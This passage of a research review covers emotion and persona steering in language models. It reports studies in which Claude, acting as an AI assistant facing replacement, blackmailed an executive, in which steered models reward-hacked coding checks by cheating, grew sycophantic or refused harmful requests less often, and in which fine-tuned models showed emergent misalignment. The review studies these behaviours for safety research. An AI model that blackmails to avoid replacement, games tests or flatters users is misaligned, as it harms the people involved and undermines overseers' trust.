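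In unsteered runs, the readings on the words naming an activity predicted its score fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 for the blissful direction and −0.74 for the hostile one. The favourite activity, admitting uncertainty, was a clear exception, with a blissful reading of only 0.004. Another was doing boring work, which had one of the higher blissful readings, 0.023, but a low score of 1,159.

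For the steering experiment, the researchers split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector to the words naming the activities in one half, at a strength of 0.5 across a range of middle layers, and left the other half alone. Steering with the blissful vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the standard chess rating scale, the first change would turn an even match into a 77% chance of winning, and the second into a 15% chance.

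The steering experiment covered 35 emotions in total. Steering along a direction changed preferences more when that direction's reading had better predicted them in unsteered runs (r = 0.85). The two measurements are independent, so their agreement means that steering probably acts on a signal the model already uses when it chooses.

The signal seems to mark a particular activity more than it sets an overall mood. If bliss had spread through the whole question, it would have made both options more attractive, with no particular reason for the choice between them to change. The emotion must instead have stayed tied to the words where the researchers added it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that some attention heads pick an option by looking up the valence at its tokens.

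The layers where steering worked are consistent with this. The readings predicted preferences about equally well throughout the model, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Beckmann and Butlin's gateway hypothesis also predicts a band of effective middle layers, though, so this result does not count against a global state.

The steering strength of 0.5 makes the shift in preferences hard to interpret. When the researchers added the blissful vector at 0.3 and asked for a description of defrauding elderly people, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it still identified the activity. At 0.5 it described making someone's day brighter and did not mention the fraud. Some of the shift in preferences may therefore come from replacing an activity with a vague impression of happiness, rather than from changing how the model evaluates the activity.

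### Blackmail and cheating

The other experiments on Claude used much weaker steering, at most 0.1, and applied it throughout the task. In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, a company's AI assistant, who learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version often recognised the scenario as a test and so did not blackmail anyone.

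In the coding test, Claude had to write programs that passed a set of checks, but no legitimate program could pass them all. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than is possible in Python. The checks only used lists of evenly spaced numbers, so Claude could cheat by what developers call reward hacking, using a formula that would give wrong totals for other lists.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
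|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Less desperation | 0% | 0% |
| More calm | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% |

The coding result held for more than one task. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as desperation increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as calm increased over the same range.

Small pushes had large effects in these two situations, which have little in common on the surface. One is about office politics and survival, and the other is about the speed of a sum. In the coding test, adding desperation made Claude cheat more, but it wrote in the same even tone as before. Subtracting calm also made it cheat more, but it wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. An emotion direction can evidently change a decision without making the text sound emotional, which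 is hard to explain if it only makes emotional words more likely.

Other emotions had less predictable effects on blackmail:

- Adding anger raised the rate until a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, Claude was so enraged that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with.
- Subtracting nervousness raised the rate. Claude became confident and showed few moral reservations.
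- Adding happiness lowered the rate, and so did adding sadness.

The differences between emotions are a partial control. If steering this strongly in any direction disrupted Claude's judgement and led to blackmail, steering toward happiness or sadness should have raised the blackmail rate too.

Readings from unsteered runs agree with the steering results but are weaker evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each fifty times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher desperate readings and lower calm readings, even before Claude began its reply. But those early readings are the same in all fifty runs of a version, so they can only help explain differences between the six versions. A tighter deadline, for example, might raise both the desperate reading and the rate of blackmail without one causing the other.

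In one transcript, the desperate reading also rose sharply at an email in which Kyle, rather than Alex, is desperate and begs a colleague to keep the affair private. The reading stayed high while Alex worked out that it had seven minutes left and decided to use the affair, then dropped when Alex answered an email of praise from the chief executive. In a coding transcript, the reading similarly rose with each failed attempt and dropped when the cheat passed the checks. The direction therefore responds to many different triggers, which was one of Anderson and Adolphs's criteria for an emotion state, but a direction that represented only the concept of desperation would also respond to all of these.

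### Flattery and harshness

In the sycophancy tests, Claude talked to users with implausible beliefs, such as a painter who thinks that their pictures predict disasters. Adding the happy, loving or calm direction made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the desperation, anger or fear direction made Claude harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

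In the painter's case, unsteered Claude politely explained coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. With the loving direction at +0.1, it told the painter that their art "connects past, present and future". With the loving direction at −0.1, it gave much the same arguments as without steering, but more bluntly. With the calm direction at −0.1, it swore and told the painter to see a psychiatrist at once.

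This trade-off between flattery and harshness is only limited evidence that the direction has broad effects, because the two are nearly opposite ends of one scale, and a direction that made Claude warmer would change both. The readings also varied within a single answer. In a reply to someone who believed their late grandfather was flickering the lights, the reading for the loving direction was high on the supportive opening and lower where Claude gently disagreed.

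It is risky to describe emotion directions as simply good or bad. Strengthening the calm direction, for example, almost eliminated blackmail and reduced cheating, but it also made Claude more willing to go along with a delusion.

### Steering arousal in Llama and Qwen

Sun and colleagues steered the model along valence and arousal instead of along individual emotions. They measured how often it refused requests, using one set of harmful requests and two sets designed to test for needless refusals.

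In Llama 3.1 8B, lowering arousal increased refusals. At a strength of −0.45, refusals rose from 20% to 86% on one set of mostly harmless requests and from 8% to 86% on the other. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5% at +0.45.

But strong steering also broke the text, as the table shows for arousal steering and the harmful requests. The figure for broken answers is a range across all three refusal tests.

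| Arousal steering | Harmful requests refused | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | about 94% | 29–71% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | under 2% |
| None | 86.5% | under 2% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | under 2% |
| +0.45 | about 5% | 29–71% |

At strengths where the text was still coherent, steering along the arousal direction changed the refusal rate by only a few percentage points. The effect was larger at +0.30, where the model refused 59.5% of harmful requests, but most of the fall to 5% came at higher strengths. Some of that later fall may have occurred because the model produced garbled text, which is not a refusal, rather than because it agreed to help.

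The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner because fewer than 1% of its answers broke, even though it needed steering strengths about seven times as large. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 89.5% to 67.0% at a strength of +3.0 and rose to 95.5% at −3.0. Refusals in the smaller Qwen3-8B also fell to 67.0%, but 17% of its answers broke.

Arousal also changed sycophancy in Llama. The researchers used multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion, and counted how often the model's answer matched that opinion. On political questions, agreement fell from 78% to 61% at −0.30 and rose to 84% at +0.30. On philosophy questions, agreement ranged only from 65% to 71%. Valence had a less consistent effect, and on one set of questions, pushing it in either direction reduced agreement.

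Sun and colleagues conclude that a single arousal axis controls two separate behaviours, answering harmful requests and agreeing with opinions. They attribute this mainly to the words each behaviour depends on. But the behaviours are not very separate, because both are ways of going along with the user. An axis that affected compliance would change both.

The result also appears to conflict with the experiments on Claude. Adding calm, a low-arousal emotion, made Claude more sycophantic, whereas lowering arousal made Llama less so. Calm is also pleasant, and the effect of its valence may have outweighed that of its low arousal. The two studies also measured different behaviours, supporting a delusion in conversation and picking the user's answer from a list.

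As a control, the researchers steered along nine random directions, and refusal stayed within two or three percentage points of its usual rate. Steering equally far in an arbitrary direction is therefore unlikely to have the same effect. But three of the nine directions lay in the valence–arousal plane, so they were mixtures of valence and arousal. If arousal controls refusal, at least some of these mixtures should have changed it too, unless the effects of valence and arousal cancelled out.

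All six emotion vectors tested, including joy and excitement, made Llama refuse more harmful requests. At a strength of 0.30, joy raised the refusal rate from 86.5% to 95.5%. This is puzzling because higher arousal was expected to reduce refusal, and Llama's own ratings place both joy and excitement high in arousal.

The joy and anger vectors both increase refusal in Llama, probably because of how Sun and colleagues built them. Each of the six emotion vectors contrasts an emotion with neutral text, so they all share a component for emotional text in general. Sun and colleagues removed this component when they calculated the arousal axis, but not when they steered with individual emotions. If emotional text in general makes Llama more cautious, both vectors would increase refusal.

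Work on smaller models supports this explanation. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, also subtracted neutral text and found no model in which happy and sad pointed in opposite directions. The lowest cosine between them was 0.32, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Jeong notes that activity in many models clusters in a narrow cone, which makes any two vectors look similar, but a shared emotional component would have the same effect. In Claude, where each direction contrasts one emotion with the average of all the others, joy and sadness point away from each other. The effect that researchers attribute to joy can therefore depend on what they subtracted to compute its direction.

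### Small models and game-playing agents

Emotion steering changes the tone of text even in very small models. Jeong steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and an independent classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 cases. The change was abrupt in GPT-2. When Jeong steered an aggressive text towards calm, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the classifier's probability of anger from 95% to 4%.

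Models differ widely in how strongly they can be steered before their text degrades. Jeong measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable and can reveal when it has become nonsense. As the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose from 30 to 52 in GPT-2, but from 15 to 1,870 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. A strength of 0.05 was enough for the large effects on Claude, so a relative strength that changes one model's behaviour can make another produce nonsense.

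*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour rather than tone, specifically the decisions models make in economic games. The researchers steered 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters towards six emotions while the models played. In one of the games, the ultimatum game, one player offers to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The researchers set the games in realistic scenarios drawn from two strategy games, Diplomacy and StarCraft II, and from ordinary jobs.

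They measured how far steering moved each decision, as a share of the possible range, and how far it moved it in the direction that studies of people would predict. On the first measure, emotion steering moved Llama 3.2 1B's decisions by an average of 39% of the range when the model reasoned before answering, while random steering moved them by 40%. With reasoning, random steering moved decisions further than emotion steering in all 23 models, by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points each time. That difference is oddly regular, so the control is worth repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

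On the second measure, emotion steering did differ from random steering, moving the same Llama model's decisions an average of 6% of the range in the human direction, compared with less than 1%. The effect was strongest for players deciding whether to accept an offer in the ultimatum game, where it exceeded 30% in a few models. It was close to zero in the Gemma models, and in a game about escalating bids, some models moved slightly in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues reasonably call emotion an unstable control.

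The researchers' directions may partly explain this. To check them, they steered one layer at a time in the Qwen2.5 models and asked the model to name its current emotion from a list. The anger vector made anger the top answer at up to 29 of 88 layers, but the fear, disgust and surprise vectors each produced the intended answer at no more than 7. Some of the vectors they used in the games may therefore have only weakly represented the emotions they were named after.

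It is less clear why random steering had such a large effect here and almost none in the refusal tests. One possibility is that small models don't strongly favour any one option in many of these games, so almost any disturbance changes their choice. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, was explicitly trained on when to refuse.

### How the patterns compare with a global state

A direction can change more than one behaviour without representing a mood, so breadth alone does not set emotion directions apart. Sun and colleagues also steered Llama along a direction that other researchers had built specifically to control refusal, and this changed sycophancy as well. Agreement with the user's political opinions fell from 78% to 57% when they steered one way and to 66% when they steered the other way.

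The way the effects vary between emotions is more informative. The happy and sad directions both lowered blackmail, whereas a global state of valence should make them push it in opposite ways. Arousal does not explain the effects either, since desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and activated, yet removing desperation lowered blackmail and removing nervousness raised it. For preferences, however, an emotion's valence predicted quite well whether a higher reading of that emotion went with liking an activity (r = 0.76). Valence seems to matter much more to how Claude ranks activities than to whether it threatens someone.

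The meaning of each emotion predicts the effects of its direction. Desperate people take extreme measures and nervous people hesitate before doing something wrong, and the directions have matching effects on the model. We would expect this if the directions are concepts that help the model predict how a character will act. Someone who favours global states could reply that every emotion is a separate global state, just as dopamine and serotonin are separate chemicals. That would fit the data, but it requires many states whose effects all happen to match the ordinary meanings of the emotion words.

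The peak in the anger results is weaker evidence against the global-state account than it seems. The effects of neuromodulators can peak too; a moderate amount of dopamine, for example, helps working memory, while too much or too little impairs it. Claude blackmailed less at high anger because its aggression no longer took the form of a calculated threat, not because it had become less aggressive, so a broader measure of hostile behaviour might have kept rising.

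All the behaviours that changed in Claude are ones that a person's feelings would affect. A desperate employee might well blackmail someone or cut corners, and a loving friend might well indulge a strange belief. These effects are all consistent with the local-content account.

Sun and colleagues have come closest to testing a task to which the emotion is irrelevant, by checking whether steering damaged Llama's abilities. Its accuracy on mathematics problems was 39.2% without steering, 38.6% at an arousal of −0.20 and 37.8% at +0.20. Arousal may have little effect on mathematics, or the steering may have been too weak to show one, since refusal of harmful requests rose by only 5 points at −0.20. Qwen3-14B would be a better model for this test, because arousal steering cut its refusals by more than 20 points and left the text intact, but Sun and colleagues tested mathematics only in Llama.

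## Whether persona traits can be steered separately

Steering one trait should change many others if a few global variables set a model's personality, but if each trait has its own content feature, researchers should be able to change one without changing the others. Persona directions provide evidence for both views. This evidence is hard to interpret largely because the directions for two traits can overlap either because the traits share a state or because of how researchers extracted the directions.

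### The map of persona space

Lu and colleagues mapped how the characters of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B vary by having the models play 275 roles. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked every role the same 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each answer came fully from the character or from an AI with only some of the character's traits. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each kind of answer to get a role vector, so a role such as robot could have two vectors, one for "fully" and one for "somewhat" in character.

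Lu and colleagues obtained between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They subtracted the average of all the vectors and ran a principal component analysis. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The other components were less alike. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective minds such as a hive to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles. Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the third component in the other two models.

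The default assistant was almost at the end of the first component and nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore define the Assistant Axis as a direct contrast between the default assistant and the other roles. They recommend this definition over the first component itself, which might measure something else in another model. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model they tested.

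### What a few components can show

Low dimensionality shows that when these models play these roles, their average activity varies mostly along a few directions, but not that the models can be steered in only a few independent ways. In a population, one component can summarise most of the variation in height and weight because tall people tend to be heavier, yet a person can gain weight without growing taller. Similarly, traits that usually occur together in characters will share a component whether or not a model can change them separately.

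The method also makes it more likely that few dimensions will be found. Each role vector is an average over many answers, which removes most of what a character thinks about any one subject. All the roles answered the same questions under similar prompts, and Lu and colleagues produced the list of roles by working with a single language model. If a list contains many fantastical beings and many office professionals, the largest difference is likely to be between those two groups. The "fully" and "somewhat" vectors may add to this, because they differ mainly in how far the model is still its usual self.

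In a second analysis, Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits, contrasting prompts that encouraged each trait with prompts that discouraged it. This time, four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. The first component again separated traits typical of an assistant, such as conscientious, from traits such as flippant and bitter. So the main axis doesn't depend on the split between full and partial role-play, though it might still depend on the style of the prompts.

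The number of components is less robust than the main axis. The same roles and questions required 19 components in Llama and four in Gemma, and within Llama, traits required fewer than half as many as roles. Either number would be hard to defend as the count of global variables behind a persona.

Lu and colleagues also gave the base version of Gemma the answers that the assistant version had written. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99. Some agreement is expected because both models processed identical text, but the result suggests that post-training did little to change how Gemma represents characters. That fits the persona selection model, in which the assistant is one of many characters learned in pre-training.

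### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested what the axis does using 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually adopt these roles while still describing themselves as an AI. Qwen gave its own name when asked for it while playing a debugger, but when the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

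Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to manipulate. The test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering reduced the rate substantially, mostly by leading the models to redirect the conversation to something harmless rather than refuse.

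At moderate strengths, the axis behaves rather like a neuromodulator, in that it affects how completely the model adopts the character supplied by the prompt. Moving away from the assistant doesn't by itself make a model malicious. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. A good deal of a character's personality therefore depends on other directions.

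But the axis also has content of its own. With strong steering away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever role the prompt gave them. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, whereas a pure gain control would not favour any particular profession.

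### Two directions with a cosine of 0.5

Directions can overlap even when the traits behind them have nothing in common. Suppose a model represents a skeptic as (1, 0, 0), a judge as (0, 1, 0) and its default assistant as (0, 0, 1), all at right angles. One common way to build a role direction is to subtract the default from the role:

skeptic − default = (1, 0, −1)

judge − default = (0, 1, −1)

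Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. All of the overlap comes from the default that the researcher subtracted from both.

Steering with strength 2 along the skeptic direction, scaled to length 1, changes the activity by about (1.41, 0, −1.41) and raises the reading on the judge direction by 2 × 0.5 = 1. But the second number, the only one specific to the judge, does not change. A researcher who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that making the model more skeptical also makes it more like a judge.

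The overlap could still be important. Both directions push the model away from its default, and if leaving the default makes the model less deferential, both will make it less sycophantic through a shared state. The cosine is 0.5 whether or not this happens. To find out, a researcher would have to steer along the shared part alone, then along what remains of each direction, and measure behaviour rather than probe readings.

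Making the directions perpendicular does not solve the problem. If the judge direction is again scaled to length 1, removing the skeptic direction from it leaves about (−0.35, 0.71, −0.35). This still pushes away from the default and now also pushes against the skeptic.

That may help explain a result in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which examined directions for the Big Five personality traits. Agreeableness and openness overlapped, and making all five directions orthogonal substantially weakened steering. The researchers conclude that some traits rely on shared meaning, and they separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Shared meaning is plausible, but removing one contaminated direction from another could also weaken steering. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trained the five directions in sequence,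 which left them nearly orthogonal, and reports independent control of several traits.

### Role directions and sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether role directions affect sycophancy, a trait those directions were not designed to control. They used role vectors that Lu and colleagues had released for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, each computed as role minus default. They compared the vectors for three critical roles with a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

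The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Each question appeared in both answer orders because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. The researchers used one half of the questions to choose the steering strengths and the other half to measure the effects, though some questions appeared in both halves across repeated splits.

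The main measure is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model prefers the user's answer. Gemma started at 1.01, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The Skeptic vector lowered this to 0.30, or about 1.35 to 1. The table also gives the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the user's answer.

| Steering vector | Gemma: log odds | Gemma: agreement | Qwen: log odds | Qwen: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
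| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles had 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on the log odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because each role was at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors of the same strength. In Qwen, the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it, because random vectors also reduced sycophancy and their effects varied widely. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one random vector in seven would match the Judge.

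A role's label only partly predicted its effect. Going by the labels, steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator should have made it clearly more sycophantic, but the changes were tiny and inconsistent. Qwen was not a fair test because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time and one of the vectors made it repeat itself. Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them. Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of their main average, so the 68% and 98% figures describe selected roles rather than critical roles in general.

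Cosine similarity between vectors was also a poor predictor of their effects on sycophancy. Every role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the purpose-built vector, so nearly orthogonal directions can have similar effects. In Gemma, Judge reduced sycophancy and Peacekeeper barely changed it, even though their cosine similarity was 0.65, higher than Judge's similarity to either of the other critical roles.

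These results fit a general state less well than they first appear to. If leaving the default assistant were enough to make Gemma less deferential, Peacekeeper should have worked too. A general effect is more plausible in Qwen, where steering along the Assistant Axis, which represents no particular role, lowered the log odds by 2.41, more than any vector in the table. But Qwen is also sensitive to random vectors, so it is hard to tell whether the drop reflects a persona or just a disturbance.

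Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether reducing agreement made the model's factual knowledge worse. They gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it judged all 16 correctly, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three answers were unclear. This evidence is reassuring but very limited, and the researchers ran no broader tests of ability.

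### Steering traits one at a time and in pairs

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers labelled a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They labelled the rest intractable. Their table lists "evil" as intractable in gpt-oss-20b because that model refused to write the examples needed to extract a direction.

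| Type of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary school teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The natural traits were mostly ones that developers want, including empathy, patience and all nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable traits, including hyperbole in both models, impoliteness in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss. But a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points, so the small gains don't show that natural traits are hard to steer. Steering against these traits would have been a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

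Even an intractable trait may have a usable direction. The researchers extracted an evil vector from a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. The evil score reached 62, though it varied greatly between answers. Sometimes the model began reasoning towards something harmful, then returned to its safety policy.

To see how traits combine, Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points from its level when steered alone. In the other 40, both fell by more than 20 points.

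All 40 of these collapses involved two steerable traits. No pair with a natural trait collapsed, although the natural trait often suppressed its partner. Some of the collapses are surprising if personality depends on a few shared states. Angry and evil should both draw on hostility, for example, but each trait weakened when the researchers added both vectors.

Too much steering could explain some of these collapses. Adding two equally long vectors at right angles produces a vector about 1.4 times as long as either one, and the researchers used the maximum strength for both. They did not test random vectors as a control, so it is unclear how many pairs would have collapsed under any steering of that strength. Too much steering is probably not the whole explanation, though, because pairs with a natural trait did not collapse under the same conditions.

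Similarity between two directions did not predict whether they combined well either. The average cosine was 0.13 for pairs that combined well and 0.24 for pairs that collapsed. In a smaller test, *PERSONA* (2026) steered only towards nervousness and found that carelessness, a correlated trait, changed 18% as much as nervousness did. That is fairly good separation, but the test covered only one pair of traits.

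### Why steering fails on some inputs

A direction can work on average and still have the wrong effect on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering towards a behaviour made the answer showing that behaviour less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

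Braun built each steering vector from pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the behaviour and one not. The vector is the average, across questions, of the difference in the model's activity between the two answers. The average represents most of these differences well if they point in similar directions, but if they don't, they partly cancel out and the average may not suit any particular question.

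Steering worked better when the individual arrows agreed more closely. For the most steerable behaviours, the arrows were about twice as long as their average, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.5 with the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, a typical cosine below 0.25. Steering was also less reliable when the activity for the two kinds of answer overlapped along the steering direction.

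Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but between 29% and 43% of questions still moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to one straight direction. This is reasonable, but a correlation across 36 behaviours in one model can't rule out other causes.

The seven kinds of prompt also produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the difference arose because Braun recorded activations at different tokens, but the vectors had similar average effects and mostly worked on the same behaviours. If two vectors for one trait can be nearly orthogonal, then finding orthogonal vectors for two traits is poor evidence that the traits are separate.

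Context can also override steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions for the Big Five traits worked well as probes, but when the researchers steered with them, explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently outweighed their effect. The study suggests that each trait may occupy a small group of directions rather than one. If so, a trait could be separate from other traits and still respond unreliably to a single vector.

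### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Side effects on safety are common, and the harmful ones tend to be larger. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered three models with five methods and recorded 990 measurements of behaviours the steering was not meant to change. Of these, 515 became worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes made up 84% of the total side effect, more than their share of the count, because the benchmark squares each change, which gives large ones more weight.

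*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more systematically. It covered 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to their own direction. The researchers steered along each of those directions at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

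Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, by a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects depend on which direction is used and not just on how strongly the model is steered.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects in all three models. At one end, answers took more initiative and explained more, and at the other they were terse. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the effects. This pattern is the clearest sign so far of a variable that many traits share, but it is closer to a general tendency to elaborate than to a mood or a character.

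Overlap between directions explains little of the variation in side effects. The cosine between two directions accounted for at most 19% of it, and the best alternative measure of similarity for 23%. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction also did not usefully predict its effect on refusal, so developers can't use a low cosine as evidence that steering is safe. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how later layers would transform the steering vector. Their estimates correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time, which suggests that many side effects arise after the steering, as later layers process the altered activity.

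A single shared state cannot produce all of these effects by itself. Suppose steering behaviour *i* changes the state by *a*ᵢ, and each unit of change in the state changes behaviour *j* by *b*ⱼ. The side effect of *i* on *j* is then *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ. Steering a behaviour has to strengthen it, so *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ must have the same sign, and so must *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ. The effects of *i* on *j* and of *j* on *i* must therefore be either both increases or both decreases.

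But among pairs of traits where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern. Models would need several shared variables, or one shared variable alongside more specific features, to produce these results.

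The dominant pattern may also be partly a product of steering. When Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers for the same 67 behaviours, the leading pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation. The comparison is imperfect because unsteered answers also vary with the prompt, whereas the steering side effects are averaged over prompts. Still, it suggests that these behaviours vary much more independently in ordinary use than when one of them is steered.

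## How fine-tuning moves a model along trait directions

In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses which direction to push the model along. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and the weights change in whatever way makes those examples more likely, without anyone choosing a direction. If this moves the model along a trait direction and also changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects, then the direction is a setting that training can change.

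### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which was the first known case of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity.

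The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20% of replies to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of replies to a wider set of 48. When they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depends on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them, not on the code alone.

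Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal and financial advice, and even on unpopular tastes in music and art. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. One of Turner and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

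Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes other behaviours. In the inference account, which is close to the persona selection model, bad examples change the model's representation of the author it is imitating, and the model uses this shared setting on every subject. The accumulation account needs no shared setting, because training changes many directions that help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviours.

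### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, such as health, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on any set of wrong answers, but not when fine-tuned on correct ones. A version of the model without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on undoing that training.

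Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number that conveys far less than a written example, yet the misalignment still spread. They infer that the training may draw on a representation the model already has. Some of the trained models mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

To look for that representation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activity as it processed pre-training text. This gave them 2.1 million latents, which they narrowed down in four steps:

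1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each latent's average activity had risen.
2. They kept 1,000 latents with large rises.
3. They steered the original model along each one, as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. This left the ten that caused the most misalignment, which they also subtracted from the misaligned models.
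4. They read the texts on which those ten latents were most active.

The strongest of the ten, the toxic persona latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts with instructions to adopt a persona. Adding this latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the same misaligned models.

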